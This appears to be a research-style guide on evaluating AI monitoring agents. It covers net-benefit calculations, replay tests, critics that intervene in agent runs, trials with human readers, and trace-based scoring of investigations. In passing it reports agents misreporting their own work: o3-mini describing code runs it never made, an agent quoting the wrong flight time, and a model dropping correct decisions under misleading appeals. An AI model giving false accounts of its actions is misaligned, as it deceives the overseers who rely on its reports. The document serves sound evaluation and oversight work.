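Suppose instead that a team has time to review only 54 alerts, just enough to cover B's. If the analysts pick 54 of A's 80 alerts at random, they find about 27 real events, fewer than B's 32, so B is better no matter how harmful a miss is. A could still be better if it ranked its most serious alerts first. Flores and colleagues recommend a different kind of measure for such fixed quotas, such as precision among the top *K* cases, where *K* is the number the team can review.

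### Net benefit and disputed costs

Medical researchers have a standard way to do this calculation without converting everything to hours. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. That threshold reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment. For a monitor, the threshold *t* is the lowest probability of a real event at which a case deserves a review. With *C* and *L* as defined above, a review is worthwhile when the probability times *L* exceeds *C*, so *t* = *C* / *L*.

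**Net benefit** is then:

net benefit = TP / *N* − (FP / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *N* is the number of cases. The formula follows from the costs. Compared with no monitor, each true positive saves *L* − *C*, and each false positive wastes *C*. Dividing the total saving by *N* × (*L* − *C*) gives the formula, because *C* / (*L* − *C*) equals *t* / (1 − *t*).

Net benefit must therefore rank the agents as the costs did. At the break-even price of 3.25 hours, *t* is 1 / 3.25, or about 31%, and *t* / (1 − *t*) is 4/9:

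- Agent A: (40 − 40 × 4/9) / 1,000 = 0.0222
- Agent B: (32 − 22 × 4/9) / 1,000 = 0.0222

Utility is measured in true positives per case. Each agent here is as useful as a monitor that caught about 22 events in 1,000 cases with no false alarms.

The exchange rate between misses and false alarms is easy to get wrong. A threshold of 10% means that a miss is as bad as ten reviews but only nine false alarms, because one of the ten reviews finds the event. Using the threshold (1/3.25) in the formula instead of the odds (4/9) would make A look better when the two are equal.

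Decision curve analysis also works for an agent that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, not probabilities. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies it to yes-or-no tests by treating a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, with further lines for acting on every case and on none. For the two agents, it comes down to four ranges:

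| A miss costs as much as | Threshold | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.7 reviews | Above 59% | No monitor |
| 1.7 to 3.25 reviews | 31–59% | Agent B |
| 3.25 to 92 reviews | 1.1–31% | Agent A |
| More than 92 reviews | Below 1.1% | Review everything |

A table like this helps when people dispute the costs or don't know them. If the head of security thinks a miss costs as much as 50 reviews and the finance department thinks it costs as much as ten, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because both should choose A. If their estimates are two and ten, the choice depends on who is right, so they need to find out more about what past misses cost.

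People who can't quantify the harm of a missed event can often say how many reviews they would accept to find one. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which is a risk threshold of 10%. Some colleagues would go as low as 6 or 7%, nobody should go below 5%, and few patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The reasonable range is therefore 5–20%.

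In their invented study, 25 of 100 men have an aggressive cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 cancers but leads to 75 unnecessary biopsies. A new blood marker would find 22 cancers with 50 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone has a slightly higher net benefit (16.7% against 16.4%), but above about 11% the marker is better. The ranking changes within the reasonable range of thresholds, so the marker is worth using only for some patients, which an evaluation at a single threshold would not show.

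*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the net benefit of a perfect classifier depends on how common the events are. The highest possible net benefit on these 1,000 cases is 0.05, but with 20 events in 10,000 cases it would be 0.002. A buyer should therefore not compare net benefits from two vendors who used different test sets.

The break-even point is also uncertain because it is calculated from small counts. If Agent A had caught 36 events instead of 40, the switch from B to A would come at 5.5 reviews instead of 3.25. With only 50 real events, a difference of four could easily be due to chance, so the break-even point needs an uncertainty range too.

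### Replaying cases as they happened

These calculations need counts from a fair test. In a replay, the agent goes through old cases in order and sees only what was available at each moment. Later information can leak into the replay through an analyst's closing note, or through an account marked "locked" because of the attack the agent is meant to find. An agent with web search may also look up what happened.

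The evaluator also has to fix the alert threshold before the test, because adjusting it on the test cases inflates the results. A common method is to set a false-alarm budget. De Negri and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of harmless validation cases raises an alarm, and keep it for the test. With 200 harmless validation cases and a budget of 5%, at most ten may raise an alarm. **Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget** is the share of real events in the test that the monitor catches at that threshold.

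Evaluations should also report the false-alarm rate measured in the test, because it can differ from the budget. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a rival monitor with fixed limits had false-alarm rates of 8–23% across sets of simulated tasks, against a target of 10%. The paper's own monitor, which keeps adjusting, stayed at 8–9% on these tasks but reached 19–37% when several conditions changed at once. The researchers had only five real robot runs for calibration, too few to set a 10% threshold.

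The last step is to compare the monitor with having no monitor and with a simple rule. The result of having no monitor is easy to calculate, because every event is a miss. Choosing the simple rule takes more care, because a weak one makes the monitor look better by comparison. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an LLM agent that sorts readings from patients at home, used two rules. Fixed limits on vital signs agreed with clinicians on the level of urgency 53.5% of the time, against 69.4% for the agent. A weaker rule, which adapted to each patient's usual values, agreed 50.1% of the time. It missed 81.7% of the cases that clinicians thought needed action, because it had learned to treat chronically abnormal readings as normal.

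### Watching training runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides nearly everything needed for a calculation of this kind. It tests whether LLMs can predict how an AI model's training will go. One of its tests, from November 2026, covers runs that fail, for instance because the reward collapses or the loss jumps and never recovers. Stopping a run early saves computing time if the run is going to fail, but throws away useful training if it is healthy.

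The researchers matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy ones from the same source. A monitor assessed each run at up to four checkpoints, using only what had been logged by then, and could raise one alarm. The researchers set its alarm threshold using runs from other sources, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The LLMs also received the run's settings, description and code. The other monitors included simple rules and boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that here used only statistics of the training curves.

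In the table, lead time and the two compute columns are shares of one run's planned budget. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is the compute saved times 100 (the number of failed runs) minus the training lost times 200 (the number of healthy runs).

| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time | Compute saved per failed run | Training lost per healthy run | Net result, in full run budgets |
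|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: sudden jump in loss | 17% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −20 |
| Rule: size of gradients | 30% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 | −21 |
| Logistic model | 35% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −7 |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −23 |

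Of the monitors compared, the boosted trees caught the most failures and, more importantly, caught them early. GPT-5.6 Sol came close on recall, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (27–46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32–51% for the trees). But its alarms came much later, so it saved only about a third as much compute. Another rule caught 51% of failures, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it relied on the same quantity they had used to label 38 of the failures.

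GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest AUROC, 0.74 against 0.72 for the boosted trees, but with a fixed threshold and real checkpoints it caught about half as many failures as the trees did. The AUROC scores come from a separate test in which the monitors saw a stretch of each run ending shortly before the failure, at 2% of the planned budget.

If an hour of useful training lost counts the same as an hour of doomed training avoided, letting any of these monitors stop runs would have been worse than having no monitor. Even the logistic model, which did the least damage, saved about nine run budgets and lost 16. A third of the runs in this test failed, and the monitors would do worse still if failures are rarer in practice. The boosted trees would break even only if about 46% of runs failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol only at about 68%.

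The answer changes if the alarm pauses the run and calls an engineer, because healthy runs can then resume and a false alarm causes only an interruption. The boosted trees raised about 82 alarms, half of them false, and saved 20 run budgets. If the engineer always judged correctly, the trees would be worth using as long as each interruption cost less than about a quarter of a run's budget. If only one run in ten failed, a larger share of the alarms would be false, and the limit would fall to about 9% of a run's budget.

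## Testing whether alerts and reports improve outcomes

In the last example, the boosted trees were worth using only if the engineer who got the alarm always judged correctly. Every utility calculation based on verdicts depends on a similar assumption. For example, Agent A's 40 catches save 20 hours each only if the alert leads someone to stop the attack and nobody would have stopped it without the alert.

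Evaluators can test directly whether alerts and reports improve outcomes by handling the same cases with and without the agent and comparing the results. This is fairly easy when the response is automatic, because software can run a case twice. A person's first attempt at a case affects their second, so tests with human readers usually assign people or cases at random to work with or without the agent.

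### A critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on AI agents that answer questions and carry out tasks. A second model, the critic, watched each step and estimated the probability that the run would fail. When the estimate exceeded 60%, the system intervened, up to three times per run. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback), and another left the action in place and added a warning to reconsider.

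By the usual scores the critic was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.936 and an F1 of 0.963 on 1,372 samples from tasks it had not seen in training. To find out whether it helped, the researchers ran each task with and without it, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | Still fails | Recovery |
| Succeeds without the critic | Disruption | Still succeeds |

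Three rates summarise the table:

- *p*, the failure rate, is the share of all tasks that fail without the critic.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of successes that the critic turns into failures.

The critic changes the success rate by:

change = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). If the critic disrupts and recovers at the same rate, the agent has to fail more than half the time for the critic to be worth having. If *d* is twice *r*, the agent has to fail more than two-thirds of the time.

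On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, all three models fell short of that threshold. The table shows the results for rollback after an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence. The paper also gives the success rate for a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, and *r* and *d* follow from the difference.

| Model | Success without critic | Success with critic | *r* | *d* | Failure rate *p* | Failure rate needed |
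|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 16% | 9% | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 18% | 18% | 43% | 49% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 11% | 47% | 36% | 81% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points. (The paper's own pooled counts for this model, 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, don't fit that result, since they would leave its success rate almost unchanged.)

All the disruptions began in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One agent was asked which star of the series *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2* and had the answer at once. After the critic intervened, the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

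Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well an agent handles correction. They have good evidence for this, since even perfect prediction of failures would have added only 4 to 8 points. But the critic also raised far more false alarms than its scores suggest. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own, yet 78 runs with the critic had three or more interventions, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 questions that the agent would have got right. In a separate comparison, Qwen-3-8B answered 51% correctly with the critic and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps.

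### Forecasting the effect from a pilot

The critic did better on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents nearly always fail. The best of four versions raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues treat this 2.8-point gain as indicating only the direction of the effect, because their test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 4 points.

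They had predicted a gain from a pilot on 50 tasks, with *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56. The failure rate needed was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, and the formula gives:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = +4.5 points

These rates come from very few tasks. The agent solved only about five of the 50 without help, so *d* describes what happened to those five. Even if the critic had made all five fail, the predicted change would have been only −0.3 points, because there was so little success to lose. The recovery rate matters more. The gain would disappear if the rate were 7% instead of 12%, which means recovering about three tasks instead of five.

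The recovery rate did turn out lower, since a gain of 2.8 percentage points from a starting point of 5.8% is possible only if *r* was below 10%, whatever *d* was. The formula is true by definition for the runs that supplied its numbers, but using it to forecast new cases also requires *r* and *d* to stay the same.

The condition is hard to meet when the monitored events are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 logins are attacks, so *p* is 0.002, and an agent prevents half of the attacks by locking suspicious accounts. If a wrong lockout is as bad as an attack, the agent does more harm than good once it locks out more than one in 1,000 legitimate users. If an attack is 100 times worse, the limit rises to about one in ten. The formula gives recoveries and disruptions equal weight, so anyone using it for a real monitor has to weight them by the harm they prevent or cause.

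### Luck and self-correction

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently even without a critic. When Vasudev and colleagues picked the better of two ordinary runs with hindsight, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 57% to 68%, so about 11% of tasks failed on one attempt and succeeded on another. The critic's recoveries amounted to only 7.7% of tasks, so all of them could have been luck, and some of the disruptions must be luck too. Chance recoveries and chance disruptions cancel out on average, so the change in the success rate is still a fair measure, but *r* and *d* are both too high.

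Agents correct many of their own mistakes, so a team that credits the monitor with every recovery that follows an alert will overstate the monitor's value. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that use computers and websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated information during household tasks and tested whether having it look at its surroundings again helped. To largely remove the effect of chance, they split each run into two continuations from the same point and turned off the model's random sampling. Across 106 tasks, looking again rescued 17 that would have failed and ruined 10 that would have succeeded. When the agent's information had been correct all along, looking again rescued two tasks and ruined six.

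They also tested a version in which the agent looked again but didn't see the result. On a separate set of tasks, the full response rescued ten, and eight of those also succeeded without the new information. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the interruption itself. An agent's reports could also help mainly by interrupting their readers, and an evaluator can check this by giving some readers only a prompt to take another look at the case.

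Xiao and colleagues argue that a monitor should predict whether intervening will help, not just detect that something is wrong. A policy built on this idea raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs. A plain anomaly detector that intervened about as often reached 72.3%, and the one-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Small pilots can make an effect look much clearer than it is. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed runs used 64% of their tokens after the first warning, compared with 30% in a pilot where the system acted on warnings. But the pilot had only ten tasks, and the 30% comes from the one failed run that set off a warning.

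### Repairs that worked

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, got much better results from interrupting agents. The agents looked up figures with tools and reported a total. Dubey used ordinary code to recalculate the total from the results the agent had received and to check that the agent had made every required call, rather than trying to predict failure. If a check failed, the system went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and reran the rest.

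Rerunning alone fixes some errors by luck, so Dubey used it as the control. The other versions added a message:

| After going back | Wrong runs corrected, of 55 |
|---|---|
| Run again, with no message | 16% |
| Ask the agent to check its work | 36% |
| Name the check that failed | 45% |
| Give the details of the error | 36% |
| Tell the agent to use its calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only version of the message that clearly beat a plain rerun once Dubey accounted for the number of versions tested. It raised success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. Plain reruns would have reached about 60%, so roughly 13 points of the 21-point gain are due to the message.

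The biggest difference from *The Intervention Paradox* is the false alarms. Dubey's checks flagged none of the 63 correct runs, and none of 64 in a later test, so no correct run was at risk of being disrupted. With *d* at zero, any recovery is a gain, however rarely the agent fails. Dubey also tested a statistical monitor that looked for unusual behaviour, which caught 54% of the failures but flagged 11 of the 63 correct runs. If repairs had worked equally well after its alarms, it would have corrected about 14 runs and put 11 correct ones at risk.

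Timing probably matters too. The checks on totals responded to an error in a finished answer, whereas the critic often intervened before the agent had made a mistake. The wording of the message is a less likely explanation, because a general request to check the work still corrected 36% of Dubey's wrong runs.

But in other settings, the content of the message makes a large difference. *RIPPLE* (2026) inserted different criticisms at the same point in coding tasks. Compared with no criticism, a specific diagnosis raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, while a general criticism of the same length and style raised it by only 2.2. A criticism that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the rate by 14.2 points and broke more working code.

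Checks like Dubey's need something that code can verify. Code can confirm that a log entry cited in a report exists, or that the agent ran a required query, but it can't determine whether a login is malicious. Repair also failed when a tool itself was broken, because Dubey's reruns returned the same bad result. The sensible response then was to stop and hand the case over.

### Whether a report helps its reader

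*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) tested how well engineers could improve an agent using reports on its failures. The paper's system, also called Insights Generator, reads hundreds of agent traces and reports why the agent fails. Twelve professional software engineers who build LLM agents tried to improve a spreadsheet agent by changing its code and prompts. Six, chosen at random, received a report from Insights Generator. The other six received one from the strongest alternative, a version of the coding tool Claude Code that splits the work among several agents. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report, and each had 90 minutes.

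The researchers then ran each engineer's agent three times on 100 new tasks. The original agent had solved 27.0%. The engineers' agents solved an average of 57.4% with the Insights Generator reports and 43.2% with the alternative. The 95% confidence interval for this 14.2-point difference is 3.6 to 24.8, which is wide but excludes zero.

This is good evidence that one report was more useful than the other. It doesn't show that the better report added 30 points, because no engineers worked without a report, and 90 minutes of expert work would probably have improved the agent anyway. The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the 27% baseline, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the groups. All six engineers in each group read the same report, so the study compares only two reports, and either may be better or worse than what its system usually produces.

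An automated version of the experiment did include a group without a report. Here a coding agent made the changes over several rounds:

| What the coding agent received | Spreadsheet tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original agent, no changes | 41–44% |
| No report and no traces | 78% |
| Reports from the alternative | 79% |
| Reports from Insights Generator | 84% |

Most of the improvement occurred even without a report. The figures for the changed agents are averages of two trials, and in one trial the results were no better with the Insights Generator reports than without a report.

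A second study, with 16 engineers and harder office tasks, was inconclusive. The averages were 20.5% with Insights Generator and 18.4% with the alternative, compared with 19.4% for the original agent. When 12 experts scored the findings in a report from each system, the averages were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, so ratings would not have revealed the difference found in the first study.

### Security analysts with and without an agent

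The largest comparison in security is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). Analysts investigated simulated alerts either by hand or with Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation agent. Those with the agent finished 45–61% faster. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), which ran the study with the agent's vendor, reports more than 140 participants and says that assisted analysts were 22–29% more accurate.

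That last figure is hard to reconcile with the results for the two scenarios, which Virtualization Review (2025) reports as 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%. These are gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms. The headline figure may use another measure of accuracy. The gain in speed seems better supported, but two simulated scenarios provide little evidence about a queue where nearly every alert is harmless.

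The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot also found gains in speed and accuracy. The survey gives the trial less weight because Microsoft evaluated its own product and the participants knew whether they were using Copilot.

How analysts use the agent's text can matter as much as whether they have it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by an LLM often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the LLM wrote the summaries together, they were more readable and consistent, and could take less effort to write.

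### Clinicians with and without alerts

A much larger trial in medicine measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) studied 16 clinics in Kenya where an LLM read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. Researchers randomly gave 52 clinicians access to the system and left 51 without it. They randomized clinicians instead of patients because clinicians could apply what they learned from the system to patients in the control group.

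Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial didn't establish that the system benefits patients, and its results make a large benefit unlikely.

The clinicians' work did improve in a review of 2,000 visits, where experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the system (odds ratio about 1.7 for each). The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although consultations with the system tended to be slightly longer.

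An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a similar tool. On their own, these results would have suggested a clear benefit to patients. Decision quality is still worth measuring, because serious outcomes are often too rare to compare. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such outcomes would require more than 100,000 patients.

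The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A utility calculation that assumed every correct alert solved a problem would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

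### When readers trust the agent too much

Security practitioners surveyed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on LLMs above hallucination as a risk. The paper proposes a study in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. The researchers would vary whether the LLM shows its reasoning, sources or confidence.

People who over-rely on a system follow its wrong advice and overlook problems it didn't flag, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the system's answer is much easier than working it out alone. A report that links each claim to the log entry behind it should therefore be safer than one that is merely persuasive.

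To measure over-reliance, an evaluator needs enough cases in which the agent is wrong, including real events that it dismissed. In a hypothetical example, suppose that analysts get 80% of cases right working alone, 95% with a correct report and 40% with a wrong one. If 90% of reports are correct, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. The gain disappears if only about 73% are correct. This is the trade-off between recovery and disruption, applied to readers instead of agents. In a real test, evaluators should measure the accuracy of unaided analysts separately for the cases the agent gets right and those it gets wrong, because cases that mislead the agent may also be harder for people.

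Asking analysts for a verdict before and after they see the report shows directly how many errors the report corrects and how many it causes. But *Trusting the Tool* also lists this procedure as a way to reduce over-reliance, so a test that uses it will make the agent look safer than it is, unless analysts also commit to a verdict first in their daily work.

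## Scoring the investigation: evidence, tool calls and inference

Trials with readers can show whether an agent's reports help, but they take many people and cases, and they don't show why a report was wrong. An evaluator has to examine the trace of the agent's investigation to find that out. The trace can also show whether the agent based a correct verdict on evidence or only on a hint in the alert's description.

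### What the trace has to record

A plain log of tool calls shows whether an agent used the right tools in the right order, but not whether it passed on the right information. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to move a flight. The agent looks up the booking, quotes a fee, gets the customer's consent and changes the date. To check the agent's work, an evaluator needs the record the tool returned, the airline's fee policy, the conversation and the change itself.

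For a monitoring agent, the trace should contain:

| Record | What an evaluator can check with it |
|---|---|
| The instructions and policies the agent received | Whether it followed them |
| Every query with its full arguments | Whether it searched the right account, machine and period |
| Every result, as the model saw it | Whether the facts in the report come from it |
| Errors and cut-off results, kept apart from empty ones | Whether "nothing found" means that a search ran and found nothing |
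| Conclusions along the way, in order | Where the investigation went wrong |
| The verdict and the report | Whether they fit the evidence |

Logs should record the evidence as the monitor saw it, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In two of the tests in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, monitors sometimes selected the right file, but the software didn't show them the relevant part. This accounts for 10–24% of their failures, depending on the test and the model. If the logs had contained only file names, the monitors would have appeared to misread the evidence.

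The wording of error messages matters too. In *Beyond Task Completion* (a different paper with the same main title), Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) contrast "Operation Failed" with a message that names the missing permission. From the second message, the agent can learn what to do next and the evaluator can see that the agent lacked access.

The record of tool calls has to come from the software that runs the tools, because agents sometimes describe calls they never made. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3-mini described running code and gathering data when it had done neither. The agent's written conclusions still help locate an error, but checking whether they reflect its real reasons takes separate tests.

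### Five checks, from cheapest to dearest

#### Required calls and their order

Ordinary code can check whether an agent made certain tool calls, and whether it made them in the right order. Akshathala and colleagues include such checks in a framework with four "pillars": the LLM, its memory, its tools and the environment it works in. They tried the framework on three simulated cloud-computing problems, running GPT-4o three times on each. In one problem, a storage area with sensitive data had been open to the public for five days. The agent had to assess the exposure and end public access without cutting off authorised services.

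| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 100% |
| Required tools used | 97% |
| Diagnosis before action | 33% |
| Looked up what depended on the resource before acting | 0% |
| Relevant memories retrieved | 13% |

The first two rows are the usual measures, and the agent looks nearly perfect on them. But only one of the three runs followed the required order, and none checked which services depended on the resource. Percentages from three runs are very rough, but these show that an agent can complete a task every time while skipping steps that keep the work safe.

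Rule checks are also worth running before an LLM judge because they can catch what the judge misses. In another scenario, agents had to find out why a payment service had slowed down. The judge gave 100% for both completion and safety, although only one of the three runs had completed the task and the rule checks counted an average of two violations of production safeguards per run. The judge cost about six cents for all three scenarios. A more thorough method, in which a second agent tested the first, cost 96 cents.

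#### Share of the relevant evidence found

The next check requires a list of the evidence that matters in each case. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* presents agents with moderation and fraud cases in which the visible page often suggests the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. For each case, the researchers listed the pages an agent needs to visit. Then:

investigation score = required pages visited / required pages

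On cases about suspicious Wikipedia edits, eight models scored between 29% and 33% for finding evidence, but an agent that never clicked on anything would usually score 25–33%. Each case lists only three or four pages as evidence, and the page that loads automatically is usually one of them. The study warns about this floor. An evaluator can avoid the problem by not scoring evidence the agent receives automatically, such as the text of the incoming alert.

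A model that reasons well can still reach the wrong conclusion if it gathers evidence poorly. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedR-Bench, which contains 1,453 patient cases from published case reports. In one test, models had to request examinations before making a diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 requested 44% of the examinations listed in the reports, the highest share of the five models. It got 72% of diagnoses right with the results it had requested, and 90% when it was given the results of all the listed examinations. Allowing more rounds of requests didn't increase the share it found, and models often asked again for results they already had. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the method is now of more interest than the scores.

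#### Grounding of each statement

A statement is grounded if something the agent retrieved supports it. Cao and colleagues describe an agent that told a customer a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00. The agent still booked the correct flight, so the benchmark gave it full marks.

The web-agent study automates part of this check. Its software extracts numbers, names and links from the agent's written reasoning and looks for them in the pages the agent visited and in a list of true facts about the case. In 12.6% of 2,424 runs, it found at least one detail that was in neither. Simple text matching can flag a total that the agent worked out correctly or accept a real number attached to the wrong account. Including the list of true facts also lets a lucky guess through, so a stricter test would compare statements only with what the agent retrieved.

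MedR-Bench scores reasoning step by step. An LLM splits the answer into steps and labels each one as restating the patient's record, repeating an earlier conclusion, irrelevant, or adding something new. Only steps that add something count as "effective". For each of these, the system searches the web and judges whether the step agrees with medical knowledge. It also splits the reasoning in the original case report into steps and looks for each of them in the answer. The three scores are:

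- efficiency = effective steps / all steps
- factuality = correct effective steps / effective steps
- completeness = reference steps found in the answer / reference steps

Suppose an answer has ten steps, of which seven are effective, so its efficiency is 70%. Six of those seven are correct, so its factuality is 86%. The answer contains three of the five reference steps, so its completeness is 60%.

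Factuality resembles precision, and completeness resembles recall. An agent can get high factuality by saying little, so the two scores should be read together. When models were given all the examination results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had a factuality of 98% and a completeness of 83%, the highest of the five models on both measures. Omissions were thus a bigger problem than false statements. Qiu and colleagues had people check 100 automatic judgements of each kind, and the checkers agreed with 98% of those on effectiveness, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness.

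MedR-Bench's method needs a slight change for monitoring agents. It never checks the steps that restate the patient's record, because it doesn't count them as effective. For a monitoring agent, those steps can be the most important. If the agent reads 286 failed logins as successful ones, the rest of its reasoning may be sensible and still lead to the wrong verdict. An evaluator should check statements about the case against the tool results, and general statements, such as what a piece of software normally does, against a reliable reference.

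#### Whether the conclusion follows

True statements can still lead to a bad conclusion. When MedR-Bench asked for treatment plans, most models had a factuality above 95%, yet the best model's plans were right only 31% of the time. (Some of the others may have been reasonable too, since many diseases have several accepted treatments.)

This check usually requires an expert or an LLM judge. In the web-agent study, the judge receives the agent's reasoning, the true facts and the correct verdict, and gives a score from 0 to 1. To score 1, the reasoning must identify the right issue, cite specific evidence and use sound logic. On 100 cases, the judge's scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.92. Knowing the correct verdict could still make a judge lenient towards weak reasoning that reaches it, so regrading some cases with the verdict hidden is worthwhile.

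An evaluator can also challenge an agent's verdict to test how firmly it rests on evidence. In the same study, the researchers sent misleading appeals after correct decisions, such as a guilty user claiming to have been banned unfairly. The GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions. It fully corrected almost none of its wrong decisions when an appeal supplied valid evidence. An agent that behaves this way is poorly suited to any job in which suspects can reply.

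#### Whether the agent examined the main alternatives

This check takes the most work because someone has to list the plausible explanations for each case and the evidence that would tell them apart. Doctors call this differential diagnosis. Case reports often describe it, so MedR-Bench's completeness score partly covers it. But the reports rarely explain why doctors ordered particular examinations, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't calculate completeness for the task of choosing examinations.

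An agent can name an alternative explanation without testing it. For the seven mail-server logins described earlier, an agent could report that a mail program might have been reconnecting. It could do so without looking for evidence that would distinguish a mail program from an attacker, such as similar bursts of logins from the same computer in previous weeks. A simple scoring rule gives one point for naming the alternative and another for running a search that could have ruled it out.

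### Finding evidence without understanding it

Scores for finding evidence and for interpreting it should stay separate, because one can improve without the other. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* shows this with its benchmark, AgentMonBench. In one part, the researchers changed five behaviours in each of 100 software projects so that the code no longer matched its documentation, while all the existing tests still passed. A monitor had to find each change and explain it. The researchers compared ordinary access to the files with a method that organises related pieces of code into a graph. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale from 0 to 1:

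| | Ordinary access | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the changed lines | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| Right location, according to LLM judges | 0.428 | 0.570 |
| Right explanation of the change | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The graph made the model much better at finding the changes but did not improve its explanations of them. Kimi K3, by contrast, improved at both, though its overlap score rose by 0.126 and its explanation score by only 0.040.

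The researchers also checked whether the monitor had the relevant evidence when it failed. In two parts of the benchmark, it had the evidence in 69–81% of failures, so better retrieval alone could have prevented at most about a third of them. In the remaining part, it always had the evidence because it received the whole history at once.

The web-agent study approached the question differently, by giving agents hints about where to look:

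| Type of case | Change in investigation score | Change in decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping fraud | +16.0 points | +11.4 points |
| Reddit moderation | +9.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Wikipedia edits | +3.2 points | 0 |

The researchers suggest that on Wikipedia, agents struggle to give up a plausible first impression even after finding evidence against it. That may be right, but the hints barely increased the evidence agents found there, so there was little reason to expect better decisions. The gains on the other cases may be somewhat too high because the researchers tried two kinds of hint and reported the better result for each model.

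### When the verdict and the investigation disagree

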